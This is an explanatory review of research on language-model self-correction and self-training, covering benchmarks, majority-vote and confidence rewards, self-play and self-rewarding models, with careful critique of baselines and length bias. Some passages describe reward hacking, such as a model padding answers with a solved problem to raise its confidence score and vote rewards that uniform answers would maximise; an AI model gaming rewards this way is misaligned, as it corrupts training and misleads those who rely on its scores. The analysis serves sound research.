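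Another round of critique helps these models little. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, CorrectBench, to compare 11 correction methods on about 100 questions from each test. The table gives some of their results, averaged over several models. MATH contains competition problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA |
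|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 86.5 | 75.1 | 18.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 92.0 | 72.6 | 16.5 |
| Self-Refine | 91.7 | 81.8 | 40.7 |
| Reflexion without external tools | 67.6 | 65.0 | 19.3 |
| Reflexion with external tools | 89.9 | 81.4 | 26.9 |

Self-Refine does well here, including on mathematics, although a plain instruction to reason step by step did just as well on GSM8K. The largest gain, on GPQA, is the least trustworthy because its baseline of 18.6% is below the 25% expected from random guessing on questions that normally have four options. This suggests that something besides reasoning was going wrong, perhaps the format of the answers. Reflexion lost 19 points on GSM8K without its tools and gained 3 with them. For reasoning models, Tie and colleagues found only marginal gains and longer running times. DeepSeek-V3, which they put in that group, stayed close to its baseline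 on most tests.

*Double-Checker* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also tested this, by prompting two small reasoning models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 to critique and revise their solutions to AIME24, the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 57.1% to 58.7%, or about half a problem, and the 32-billion-parameter model's rose from 72.1% to 72.9%, or about a quarter of a problem. The smaller model never produced an informative critique and the larger one did so 8.5% of the time, so even these small gains probably came more from the second attempt than from the critiques.

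Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on 1,730 examples, many of which showed a critique followed by a corrected solution. The 7B model reached 66.4% on AIME24 and the 32B model 79.8%, compared with 57.1% and 74.6% after training on the same problems without critiques. The critiques helped the two models in different ways. The 7B model scored only 57.3% on its first answer and gained the rest over three rounds of review. The 32B model already scored 77.7% on its first answer, so most of its improvement came from reasoning better the first time.

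The paper's abstract describes the improvement on AIME problems as "from 4.4% to 18.2%", which could lead to a bad headline because it reads like a score that quadrupled. Those figures are the smallest and largest gains in percentage points, but the largest gain in the results table is 14.2 points, from 54.4% to 68.6%.

*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on critiques it wrote itself. A 7B model from the same DeepSeek family went from 55.6% to 60.2% on AIME24, then to 63.1% after reinforcement learning that rewarded specific and truthful reflections. A control model fine-tuned on its own correct solutions, without critiques, reached 57.9%, so about half of the first gain came from extra training alone. Gains were smaller at other sizes. The 14B model rose by 0.9 points, and a 1.5B model did slightly worse than its control.

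Both projects used the right answers in training, which is why the trained models can work without an answer key. Xu and colleagues had larger models write the critiques and told them whether each solution was correct. Wang and colleagues kept only the self-written critiques that agreed with the known answers, and used a strong outside model (they suggest GPT-4o) to score the reflections.

The two papers also report very different baselines on GPQA. Xu and colleagues scored the untrained 7B model at 20.7% and their trained version at 44.4%, more than double. Wang and colleagues scored what appears to be the same untrained model at 47.1%.

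### Tests from 2026

Two studies from 2026 returned to plain prompting with newer models. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, chose tasks where they expected revision to help. One was SAT, a logic problem in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a long formula. These values are hard to find but easy to check. BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning puzzles, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a set of expert-level questions. Each cell gives accuracy before and after revision.

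| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | HLE, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro (3 Pro Preview; 2.5 Pro on HLE) | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

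Self-critique without the right answer is called intrinsic self-correction, and it can improve answers. On SAT, it changed at most 2.1% of answers from right to wrong. On HLE, the Gemini model's revisions fixed 10.6% of the answers and broke 9.3%, for a small net gain. In the word game Codenames, which has no clear right answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

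Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, ran a broader test on 29 open-weight models. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. It also lowered accuracy for 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal reasoning. Pressing the models harder to change their answers lowered accuracy more. On BoolQ, all five of Zhang's prompts lowered the average score, and the most neutral one lowered it least.

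Zhang also gives a formula that explains much of the disagreement between studies:

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H

Revision raises a model's accuracy only if it repairs more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. One 14B reasoning model on GSM8K repaired 48.1% of its wrong answers and spoiled 4.2% of its right ones, which raised its accuracy by 6.5 points from 79.5%. With the same two rates, a model that began at 95% would lose 1.6 points because it would have so few wrong answers to repair. At those rates, revision stops helping when initial accuracy reaches about 92%. GPT-4 began at 95.5% on GSM8K in 2023, so its review would have had to spoil very few right answers to avoid lowering its accuracy.

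Weak models make plenty of errors but write poor critiques. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) calls prompted self-correction brittle and mostly suited to large models that already reason well. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) finds that small models become less accurate once self-correction runs beyond a certain length.

The most dramatic gain in Zhang's study needs the same caution as the GPT-4 headline. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K after revising its answers, but Tie and colleagues measured the same model at 81.6% on a sample of the same test without any revision. The initial 17.4% probably reflects a problem unrelated to mathematical ability. If so, the gain came from making up for a flaw in the experiment's set-up.

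Neither study compared revision with a vote over fresh answers using the same amount of compute, a test that debate failed in 2023. The studies also didn't include the strongest models available in December 2026. If Zhang's formula holds for those models, prompting them to review their answers should help little on questions they nearly always get right, and should help more on hard problems whose answers are easy to check.

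## Training a model on its own answers

To make an improvement last beyond a single answer, researchers can fine-tune the model on answers it has written itself. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, did this with Google's PaLM-540B and reported a rise from 74.4% to 82.1% on GSM8K. (They are a different team from the Huang and colleagues who tested self-correction a year later.)

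Jack Clark described the result as "Recursively self-improving LMs (!!!)" in the title of *Import AI 308*, an issue of his AI research newsletter. In his summary, he described the method correctly and called the results "mindblowing", but did not mention how many times the loop had run. He also concluded, more calmly, that the models of 2022 were more capable than they appeared and that methods like this one help bring out the hidden ability. Later evidence mostly supports that conclusion. The Decoder, a news site, did not mention recursion and said that the answers used for training "are not necessarily the correct ones". It reported the gains as 1.1 to 7.7 percent, though they were percentage points.

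Readers on an AI safety forum were more reserved. One thought "self-improvement" was a reasonable name for the method, but only vaguely related to what safety researchers meant by the term in the 2010s, which was an AI that improves its own architecture. Another looked for repeated rounds in the paper and found none.

### From sampled solutions to training data

The method builds on the majority vote described earlier. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* had already suggested using the vote to produce training data, so that a model could get in one attempt what had previously taken many. Huang and colleagues did it in these steps:

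1. Take the questions from a test's training set, without their answers.
2. Have PaLM write 32 step-by-step solutions to each question, with a few solutions written by people in the prompt as examples.
3. Find the most common final answer and keep every solution that reaches it.
4. Write each of those solutions in four formats, with and without the reasoning and with and without worked examples, so that the model does not become tied to one style of prompt.
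5. Fine-tune PaLM on the result.

In one of the paper's examples, Stefan's family orders a $10 appetizer and four $20 main courses, and leaves a 20% tip. Two of three solutions give a total of $108. The third omits the appetizer and gives $96. Without being told the correct answer, the system keeps the first two solutions, including their reasoning, and drops the third.

The abstract describes the training answers as "high-confidence", but the system keeps the winning answer to every training question, however narrow the vote. This does limited damage because a wrong winning answer usually has fewer solutions supporting it and so contributes fewer training examples.

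People supplied the questions and the worked examples (eight for GSM8K). They also chose questions with short final answers that a program can count.

### What the two scores compare

The table gives the accuracy that Huang and colleagues report for PaLM before and after training. DROP tests reading and arithmetic, ARC and OpenBookQA are multiple-choice science tests, and the two ANLI sets test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

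| Test | Before, one answer | Before, vote | After, one answer | After, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.5 | 74.4 | 73.5 | 82.1 |
| DROP | 70.6 | 78.2 | 76.2 | 83.0 |
| ARC (challenge set) | 85.2 | 88.7 | 88.3 | 89.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 86.4 | 90.0 | 93.0 | 94.4 |
| ANLI-A2 | 58.9 | 64.5 | 65.3 | 66.5 |
| ANLI-A3 | 60.6 | 63.4 | 67.3 | 67.9 |

The 74.4% and the 82.1% both come from votes. Huang and colleagues used 40 solutions for the first and 32 for the second, so the trained model did not have the advantage of more attempts. The abstract would have exaggerated the gain from training if it had compared the trained model's vote with the untrained model's single answer, which would have shown a rise from 56.5% to 82.1%.

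The comparison slightly favours the trained model, because the researchers chose its sampling temperature of 1.2 after trying four settings on the tests themselves, whereas the untrained model used the 0.7 recommended in earlier work. Scores at the four settings differed by only a few points.

Most of what happened is clear from comparing the second and third columns of scores. On GSM8K, the trained model scores 73.5% with a single answer, almost exactly what the untrained model scores with a vote. On OpenBookQA and both ANLI sets, its single answer beats the untrained model's vote. This is a practical gain because a company that runs a model millions of times would much rather pay for one answer than for 40. Huang and colleagues also found that a vote over five answers after training beat a vote over 32 before it.

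Training on all six sets together also raised PaLM's scores on six other tests. The largest gains, of 8 to 10 points, were on ANLI-A1 and MNLI, which use the same kind of question as the ANLI sets used in training. The gains were 3.2, 2.5 and 1.0 points on the three tests that the researchers considered really different from the training sets.

### One round of training

Huang and colleagues report a single round of training, so the paper contains no evidence of recursive improvement. People designed the training procedure, and PaLM did not change it. A second round would probably have gained less, because the trained model's answers vary less and a vote among similar answers has less to correct. The researchers cite this reduced variety to explain why the model needed a higher sampling temperature.

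"Large Language Models Can Self-Improve" tested whether PaLM could write its own questions. Given ten real GSM8K problems, the model generated new ones, and the system kept those on which the model's answers largely agreed. Training on them raised the single-answer score from 56.5% to 66.2% and the majority-vote score from 74.4% to 78.1%. The model could therefore replace some of the human input, but with about half the gain from real questions.

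The method also depends on starting with a capable model. On UL2, a public model with 20 billion parameters, majority-vote accuracy rose only from 6.4% to 7.9% on GSM8K and fell from 54.9% to 54.7% on ARC. In the conference version of the paper, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2023) added this to their limitations, explaining that larger models reason better from examples and that their confidence tracks correctness more closely.

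### Why a majority vote can teach anything

A model can learn from answers it already gives, and a made-up test of 100 questions shows how. On 70 of the questions, the model gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the other 30, it gives the right answer 20% of the time, and its most common answer is a particular wrong one. Training continues until the model always gives its most common answer to each question, which raises its average score from 48% to 70%.

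| | 70 questions | 30 questions | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, before training | 60% | 20% | 48% |
| Vote over many answers | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| One answer, after training | 100% | 0% | 70% |

The model gains 22 points without receiving any new facts. It could already answer 70 questions correctly before training, but not reliably, and training made it reliable.

The loss is in the middle column, where the model used to get the 30 questions right one time in five and now never does. Before training, the disagreement among its answers was a sign that something was wrong. Afterwards its answers all agree, so it looks confident, and another vote can't detect or repair the error. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle in later systems, where a popular wrong answer is rewarded and gets a larger share of the vote in each round. The cycle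 is most likely on hard questions, where the majority may share a systematic error, as *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

In the example, training cannot raise the model's score above 70%, the score of the original vote. PaLM did beat its original vote, scoring 82.1% in a vote after training, probably because it trained on one set of questions and was tested on another. Practice on whole solutions can make the individual steps more reliable. On a new question, that may be enough for the right answer to win a vote it would otherwise have narrowly lost.

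### The vote as a reward

By 2025 developers were training reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program could check. Many used an algorithm called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and each answer i receives a reward rᵢ. Training then makes the answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely:

advantageᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

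Normally the reward depends on a known answer. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, uses the model's most common answer instead. The model answers a question 64 times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Each answer earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 if not. Unlike PaLM in 2022, the model produces new labels as it changes, so the labels can improve during training.

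The abstract reports a gain of "approximately 211%" on AIME 2024. The score rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, which is 27 points, or about eight more problems out of 30. These are some of the results:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
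| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The model in the headline got slightly worse on GPQA. Mistral-Nemo, a model outside the table, went from 0.8% to zero on AIME.

The remaining human input was the test questions. TTRL trains a model on the same questions used to score it, without their answers, and went through the AIME problems 80 times. That is a legitimate way to solve a fixed list of problems, but the score is weak evidence of how well the model would do on new ones. Zuo and colleagues therefore also measured transfer, and found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one test raised its scores on the others.

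At the start, voting gave the right AIME answer 37% of the time. Much of the rise to 40.2% therefore repeats the 2022 result, with the model learning to give in one attempt answers it could already reach by voting. Gains were larger on AMC, an easier set of competition problems, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model finished more than 20 points above its original vote.

Zuo and colleagues explain that training could work even though 63% of the labels were wrong because 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The 92% is a real measurement, but it makes the training signal look better than it was. Suppose the right answer is 12, and ten attempts produce 12 once, 15 twice and seven other numbers once each. The vote picks 15 as the label. The seven other numbers earn nothing, so seven of the ten rewards are correct. The remaining three rewards are wrong, and they make the model more likely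 to answer 15 and less likely to answer 12.

### Confidence as the reward

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, did without the vote as well. Their method, Intuitor, rewards a model for being sure of what it writes. It measures this as

self-certainty = (1/n) Σᵢ KL(U ‖ pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer, and pᵢ is the set of probabilities the model gives to every possible next token at position i. U gives all tokens the same probability, and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The score is zero when pᵢ matches U at every position, and high when the model gives most of the probability to a few tokens.

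The training material was 7,500 competition problems from MATH, without their solutions. The table compares four versions of Qwen2.5-3B. LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval-O are programming tests.

| Reward in training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Known answer | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
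| Confidence | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

The abstract's claim that Intuitor "matches" training with known answers in mathematics is a little generous, since Intuitor scored 2 to 3 points lower. More surprisingly, Intuitor raised LiveCodeBench programming scores by six points, which the paper gives as a 65% gain, while training on known mathematics answers produced no gain there. One possible reason is that Intuitor rewards the whole text of an answer, and the trained models began to reason in words before writing code.

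The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K. Before this training, it wrote repetitive nonsense when the researchers prompted it as a chatbot. It could not have learned that much mathematics from its own confidence, so most of the gain must come from learning to answer in the expected form.

After only ten training steps, the 3B model scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH, slightly more than at the end of training. Ten steps seem too few to build a new ability, which suggests that here too, training drew out one the model already had.

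### Self-play with "zero data"

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), a different team from Intuitor's, removed the questions too and announced "state-of-the-art performance with ZERO DATA". One model both invents programming puzzles and solves them.

Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and an output. If the program doubles the numbers in a list and adds them up, the input 1, 2, 3 gives the output 12. The solver gets two of the parts and works out the third. It may have to predict the output, find an input that gives 12, or write a program that fits several examples. A Python interpreter runs the code to check the answer.

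The model also earns a reward for inventing a good puzzle. If the solver succeeds in a share s of its attempts, the reward is

1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

The model receives a reward of 0.75 for a puzzle that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts, and 0.25 for one that the solver gets right in six. It receives no reward for puzzles that the solver always or never gets right. As the solver improves, puzzles that used to bring a reward no longer do, and the model has to invent harder ones.

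Training raised the average mathematics score of a 7B model by 10.9 points and that of a 7B code model by 15.2, although it included no mathematics problems. On mathematics and programming combined, the result was 1.8 points ahead of earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human examples. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points at 3B to 10.2 at 7B and 13.2 at 14B.

"Zero data" refers only to this last stage of training. The starting models had already been trained on vast amounts of human text and code, and the coding model's larger gain suggests that this mattered. People also chose the three kinds of puzzle and the reward. The most important input is the Python interpreter, which provides feedback from outside the model. The paper states this openly. The method resembles AlphaGo Zero in this respect, since the rules of Go determine the winner.

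Other systems lack such a referee. *LongZero* (2026) describes R-Zero as a system in which a challenger sets problems, a solver attempts them, and the two develop together. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) started with a 3-billion-parameter model and a single prompt naming a topic, such as algebra word problems. They rewarded the solver by majority vote in arithmetic and algebra, and in programming by the share of tests its program passed, which the model had written itself.

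| Training | Multiplication | Linear equations | Codeforces programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 44.0 | 32.0 |
| Self-questioning | 94.8 | 60.0 | 39.1 |
| Self-questioning, rewarded for format only | 82.6 | 55.3 | not tested |

The bottom row is a kind of control that many of these papers lack. It rewards the model for presenting its answer properly, whether or not the answer is right. In multiplication this produced only a small part of the gain, so the model was learning something from the vote, but in algebra it produced 11 of the 16 points gained.

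### Random and wrong rewards

Shao and colleagues took such controls further in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards that should have been useless, and measured the gain on MATH-500 in percentage points. These are the figures as Chandak, Goel and Prabhu quote them:

| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Known right answer | 28.8 |
| Majority vote | 26.5 |
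| Deliberately wrong answer | 24.6 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct format only | 16.4 |

On this model, the majority vote raised the score only five points more than a coin toss did. A paper that reported only the first two rows would have made voting look nearly as informative as an answer key.

A random reward might teach a model something, even though on average it favours no answer over any other. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found one reason when they gave several algorithms a choice between two equally good options. GRPO drifted towards whichever option the model had preferred at the start, while the classic algorithm, REINFORCE, showed no such drift, as expected. If the preferred answer is usually right, that drift raises the score, much as a vote does.

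*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews three competing explanations for the gains. The first is that clipping, GRPO's limit on the size of each update, strengthens the model's existing habit of reasoning in code. The second is that the model had already seen the test questions (contamination). Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to contamination, and proposes that the training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. The third explanation is that strong models gain regardless of which model family they belong to, because the bias from clipping is too small to carry a signal.

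*Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, since the studies used different prompts, models and settings. Contamination explains why the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release, but it does not explain everything. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens, which it cannot have memorised. The outcome depended sharply on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The researchers conclude that the prompt draws out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

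The vote and the confidence score do carry information, but a gain on a Qwen model alone cannot show how much. TTRL raised Llama-3.1-8B's MATH-500 score by 15 points, whereas random rewards did little for Llama models or made them worse. When Zhao, Kang and colleagues tried random rewards in Intuitor's set-up, the model collapsed. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines a wider set of surprising claims of this kind and traces the conflicting results to how well each model already suited the task.

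### Starting scores that were too low

Chandak and colleagues checked seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards* and three on confidence rewards. They compared the score each paper gave for its untrained model with official or standardised results for the same model. In most of the papers, the starting score was much too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the untrained model does when tested properly.

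*Spurious Rewards* reports a starting score of about 49% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while a standardised evaluation puts it at about 64%. Training with a random reward adds 21 points to the lower baseline, bringing the score to roughly 70%, only about six points above the higher one. The 15-point gap between the baselines could come from details such as the prompt, the sampling temperature, the length limit or the way a program extracts the answer. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that one study of random rewards left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, and that Qwen's mathematics models are highly sensitive to such changes.

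This comparison is limited because Chandak and colleagues used published scores and did not rerun the trained models. A better test set-up might raise the score after training too, in which case the gain would be larger than their figures suggest. Their evidence shows that many of the reported gains are unreliable, but it doesn't establish what the true gains were.

TTRL's results show signs of the same problem. Its starting score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 is 46.7%. Against a baseline of 64%, the rise to 83.4% would be about 19 points instead of 37, still a substantial gain. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest problems and 36.3% of the medium ones. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, not far below the limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71.2% of them, with answers averaging 624 tokens. Since the model initially did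 worse on easy problems than on medium ones, it probably didn't lack the mathematical ability to solve them. It may have been rambling until it reached the token limit, and training taught it to finish sooner.

### Collapse, and the repairs of 2026

A model can raise these rewards without getting better at anything. The vote measures only whether the model's answers agree with each other, so a model that answered "0" to every question would earn the maximum reward.

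Confidence scores can be exploited in the same way, as Zhao, Kang and colleagues showed in a test of Intuitor. When a frozen copy of the original model did the scoring, the model in training began, around the hundredth update, to raise its score by adding a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer. The answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. The run stayed stable when the current version of the model did the scoring. Accuracy also collapsed when the researchers trained the model to maximise its confidence directly, without comparing answers within a group.

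That stability may not last through longer training. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) asks whether rewarding average confidence keeps improving a model's reasoning, and proposes a more selective reward to sustain the gains. The method ranks the tokens of each answer by certainty and compares answers at several ranks. The paper reports higher scores than those of earlier methods of this type, and the reward still comes entirely from the model.

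*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that other researchers have documented patterns of failure and collapse in training on majority votes, and investigates when a vote can be trusted. Part of the difficulty is chance, because a small sample can easily pick the wrong answer when two answers are almost equally common. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer only when agreement is strong, and otherwise using the vote to rule out unlikely answers.

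Other repairs bring back a check from outside. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses tools to verify answers before they count as the consensus, which can overturn a popular wrong answer. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and the solver. (A model that scores open-ended answers raises problems of its own, which the next section takes up.)

Self-play has spread beyond programming puzzles. LongZero applies it to reasoning over long texts, and *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies it to agents that answer questions by searching. In Dr. Zero, a proposer and a solver start from the same model and take turns improving. As the solver improves, the proposer receives less reward for simple questions. Humans don't write the training questions or the answers, but both models rely on an external search environment.

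## Letting a model grade its own training data

A majority vote can select training data only when answers are short enough to match and count, so it doesn't work for open-ended requests such as writing a cover letter. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model score its own answers to such requests and then trained it on the results. The team, from Meta and New York University, started with Meta's Llama 2 70B. The final model ranked above Claude 2, Gemini Pro and one version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard.

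The paper appeared in January 2024, and by the end of the month commentators were asking whether it could lead to superhuman models or artificial general intelligence (AGI). De Gregorio (2024), in *Meta’s Self-Rewarding Models, the Key to SuperHuman LLMs?*, saw a reasonable path to the first superhuman models and a step towards people losing control of them. The newsletter TheTechOasis wrote that the model improves "while humans remain out of the loop". Weights & Biases' *Self-Rewarding LLM's* is subtitled "The Solution to AGI?" and describes "nearly unlimited potential", though it includes a section of caveats. The Decoder's *Meta's Self-Rewarding LLMs are designed to overcome the limitations of human feedback* was more careful, noting that the judge behind the leaderboard favours long answers and that the model's answers had been getting longer.

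### One round of training

Each round has five steps:

1. A separate model writes new prompts, using existing ones as examples.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer out of five. It does this three times, and the system averages the scores.
4. The system pairs the best answer with the worst, and drops the pair if their scores are equal.
5. Training makes the model more likely to write the better answer and less likely to write the worse one.

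The grading prompt awards one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The last step uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

Here w is the winning answer and l the losing one. π is the probability the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability from a fixed reference copy, usually the model before the round. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference copy. The loss falls when the winner gains more probability than the loser. Including losing answers seems to matter, because when Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 11,254 answers with perfect scores instead of on pairs, the model did no better than before.

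The new model then writes and grades the answers for the next round. This is closer to recursive self-improvement than PaLM's single round of training on its own answers, because each round also changes the grader, which is part of the system doing the improving. The rest of the training procedure stays the same from round to round.

The "three iterations" in reports include the first model, which learned only from the starting examples. The model graded its own training data in only two rounds, with 3,964 pairs in the first and 6,942 in the second.

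### What came from outside

Nobody labelled the new answers, so people were out of the loop in that sense. The loop still depended on several things from outside:

- 3,200 human-written examples of prompts and good answers, from a public dataset called Open Assistant.
- 1,630 examples of grading. An early version of the model wrote the grades, and the researchers kept those that put the answers in the same order as human raters had.
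- The new prompts, which came from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a fixed model that Meta had already trained on more than a million human annotations.
- Claude 2, which compared successive versions of the model on 253 validation prompts to help choose when to stop training.

Without the grading examples, the model gave nearly every answer a 4, and the two rounds produced only 541 and 429 usable pairs. The resulting models still improved, but much less. The wording of the grading prompt also mattered. Before any training on grading, the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs when it used the five-point checklist, but on only 26.6% with an earlier multiple-choice prompt.

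The separate prompt writer is probably the easiest of these to replace. Yuan and colleagues tested whether the trained models could write new prompts themselves, and the models succeeded in all 30 trials.

### The win rate and the other results

In AlpacaEval 2.0, the model under test and GPT-4 Turbo both answer 805 requests, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo picks the better answer to each. The table lists the resulting win rate alongside other results from the same paper. MT-Bench is a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and Natural Questions tests factual knowledge.

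| Measure | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (%) | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| GSM8K (%) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (%) | 57.5 | 54.5 | 53.1 |
| Natural Questions (%) | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 |
| MMLU (%) | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.4 |
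| Agreement with human rankings (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |

The win rate doubled, but the third model still lost about four comparisons in five. It beat the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 15.76%, but not the March 2023 version, which scored 22.07%.

On questions with known answers, the model either did not improve or got slightly worse. ARC-Challenge is weak evidence of this, because it measures which option the model assigns the highest probability, and the training did not aim to change that. GSM8K is stronger evidence, although the third model still beat the 50.7% scored by a version trained only on the 3,200 human-written examples. The model also failed to improve on the mathematics and logic requests in AlpacaEval. Yuan and colleagues concluded that their training mainly helps models "better utilize their existing knowledge".

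The last row is the most relevant to recursion, since a better grader could produce better training data. Agreement with human rankings rose by 3 points over the two rounds of self-grading, after the human-filtered grading examples had already raised it by 13.6 points, from 65.1% to 78.7%. The win rate rose by 5.4 points in the first round and 5.1 in the second, so the improvement did not speed up, even though the second round used nearly twice as many pairs.

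### Why a model judge favours long answers

A longer answer usually contains more information, and a judge can mistake that for quality. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) calls the amount of information "information mass" and gives an example in which GPT-4 preferred a padded answer to a simple question. The self-rewarding checklist probably encouraged the same mistake, because it adds points for what an answer covers and never subtracts any for padding. If longer answers win more often, DPO trains the model to write longer answers, and the next round starts from those. A GPT-4 judge with the same preference for length then scores the result.

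*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on AlpacaEval by scoring GPT-4 Turbo against its own normal answers, changing only the instruction about length. The model won 22.9% of comparisons when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. That 41.4-point difference is about four times the gain that made the self-rewarding model famous.

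Dubois and colleagues then built a correction. They fitted a formula that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the difficulty of the request and the difference in length:

P(win) = logistic(model + φ × tanh(length difference / s) + difficulty)

Here s is the standard deviation of the length differences and φ measures how much length sways the judge. Setting the length difference to zero estimates the win rate for answers of equal length. With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's scores in the experiment ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

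Yuan and colleagues published before this correction existed, and their paper has no corrected score. The corrected scores of other models make it doubtful that the famous ranking would survive:

| Model | Answer length (characters) | Win rate | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 |
| Claude 2 | 1,069 | 17.2 | 28.2 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 |
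| Snorkel-Mistral | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 |

The self-rewarding model would have had to gain about 8 points from the correction to stay ahead of Claude 2, and about 10 to stay ahead of the June GPT-4. The two models in the table whose responses were about as long lost 3.5 and 4.9 points.

Correcting for length has a weakness too, because people also like detail. *Explaining Length Bias* reports that human raters preferred GPT-4's concise answers to its standard ones only 10.8% of the time. The raw AlpacaEval score of 16.0% was closer to that figure than the corrected score of 35.2%. But Dubois and colleagues found that the correction brought the ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models (the correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98). The corrected score therefore seems better for ranking models than for predicting which of two answers a person would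 choose.

### Evidence in the method's favour

Yuan and colleagues also compared answers themselves, using 50 prompts and pairing each model's answer with one from the version trained only on human-written examples. Three of them judged each pair without knowing which model had written which answer, and the majority decided. Later models won by larger margins, as they had when GPT-4 was the judge. This makes it less likely that only a model judge would find an improvement. But the sample was small, the judges had a stake in the result, and they could still see the length of each answer, which may have swayed them.

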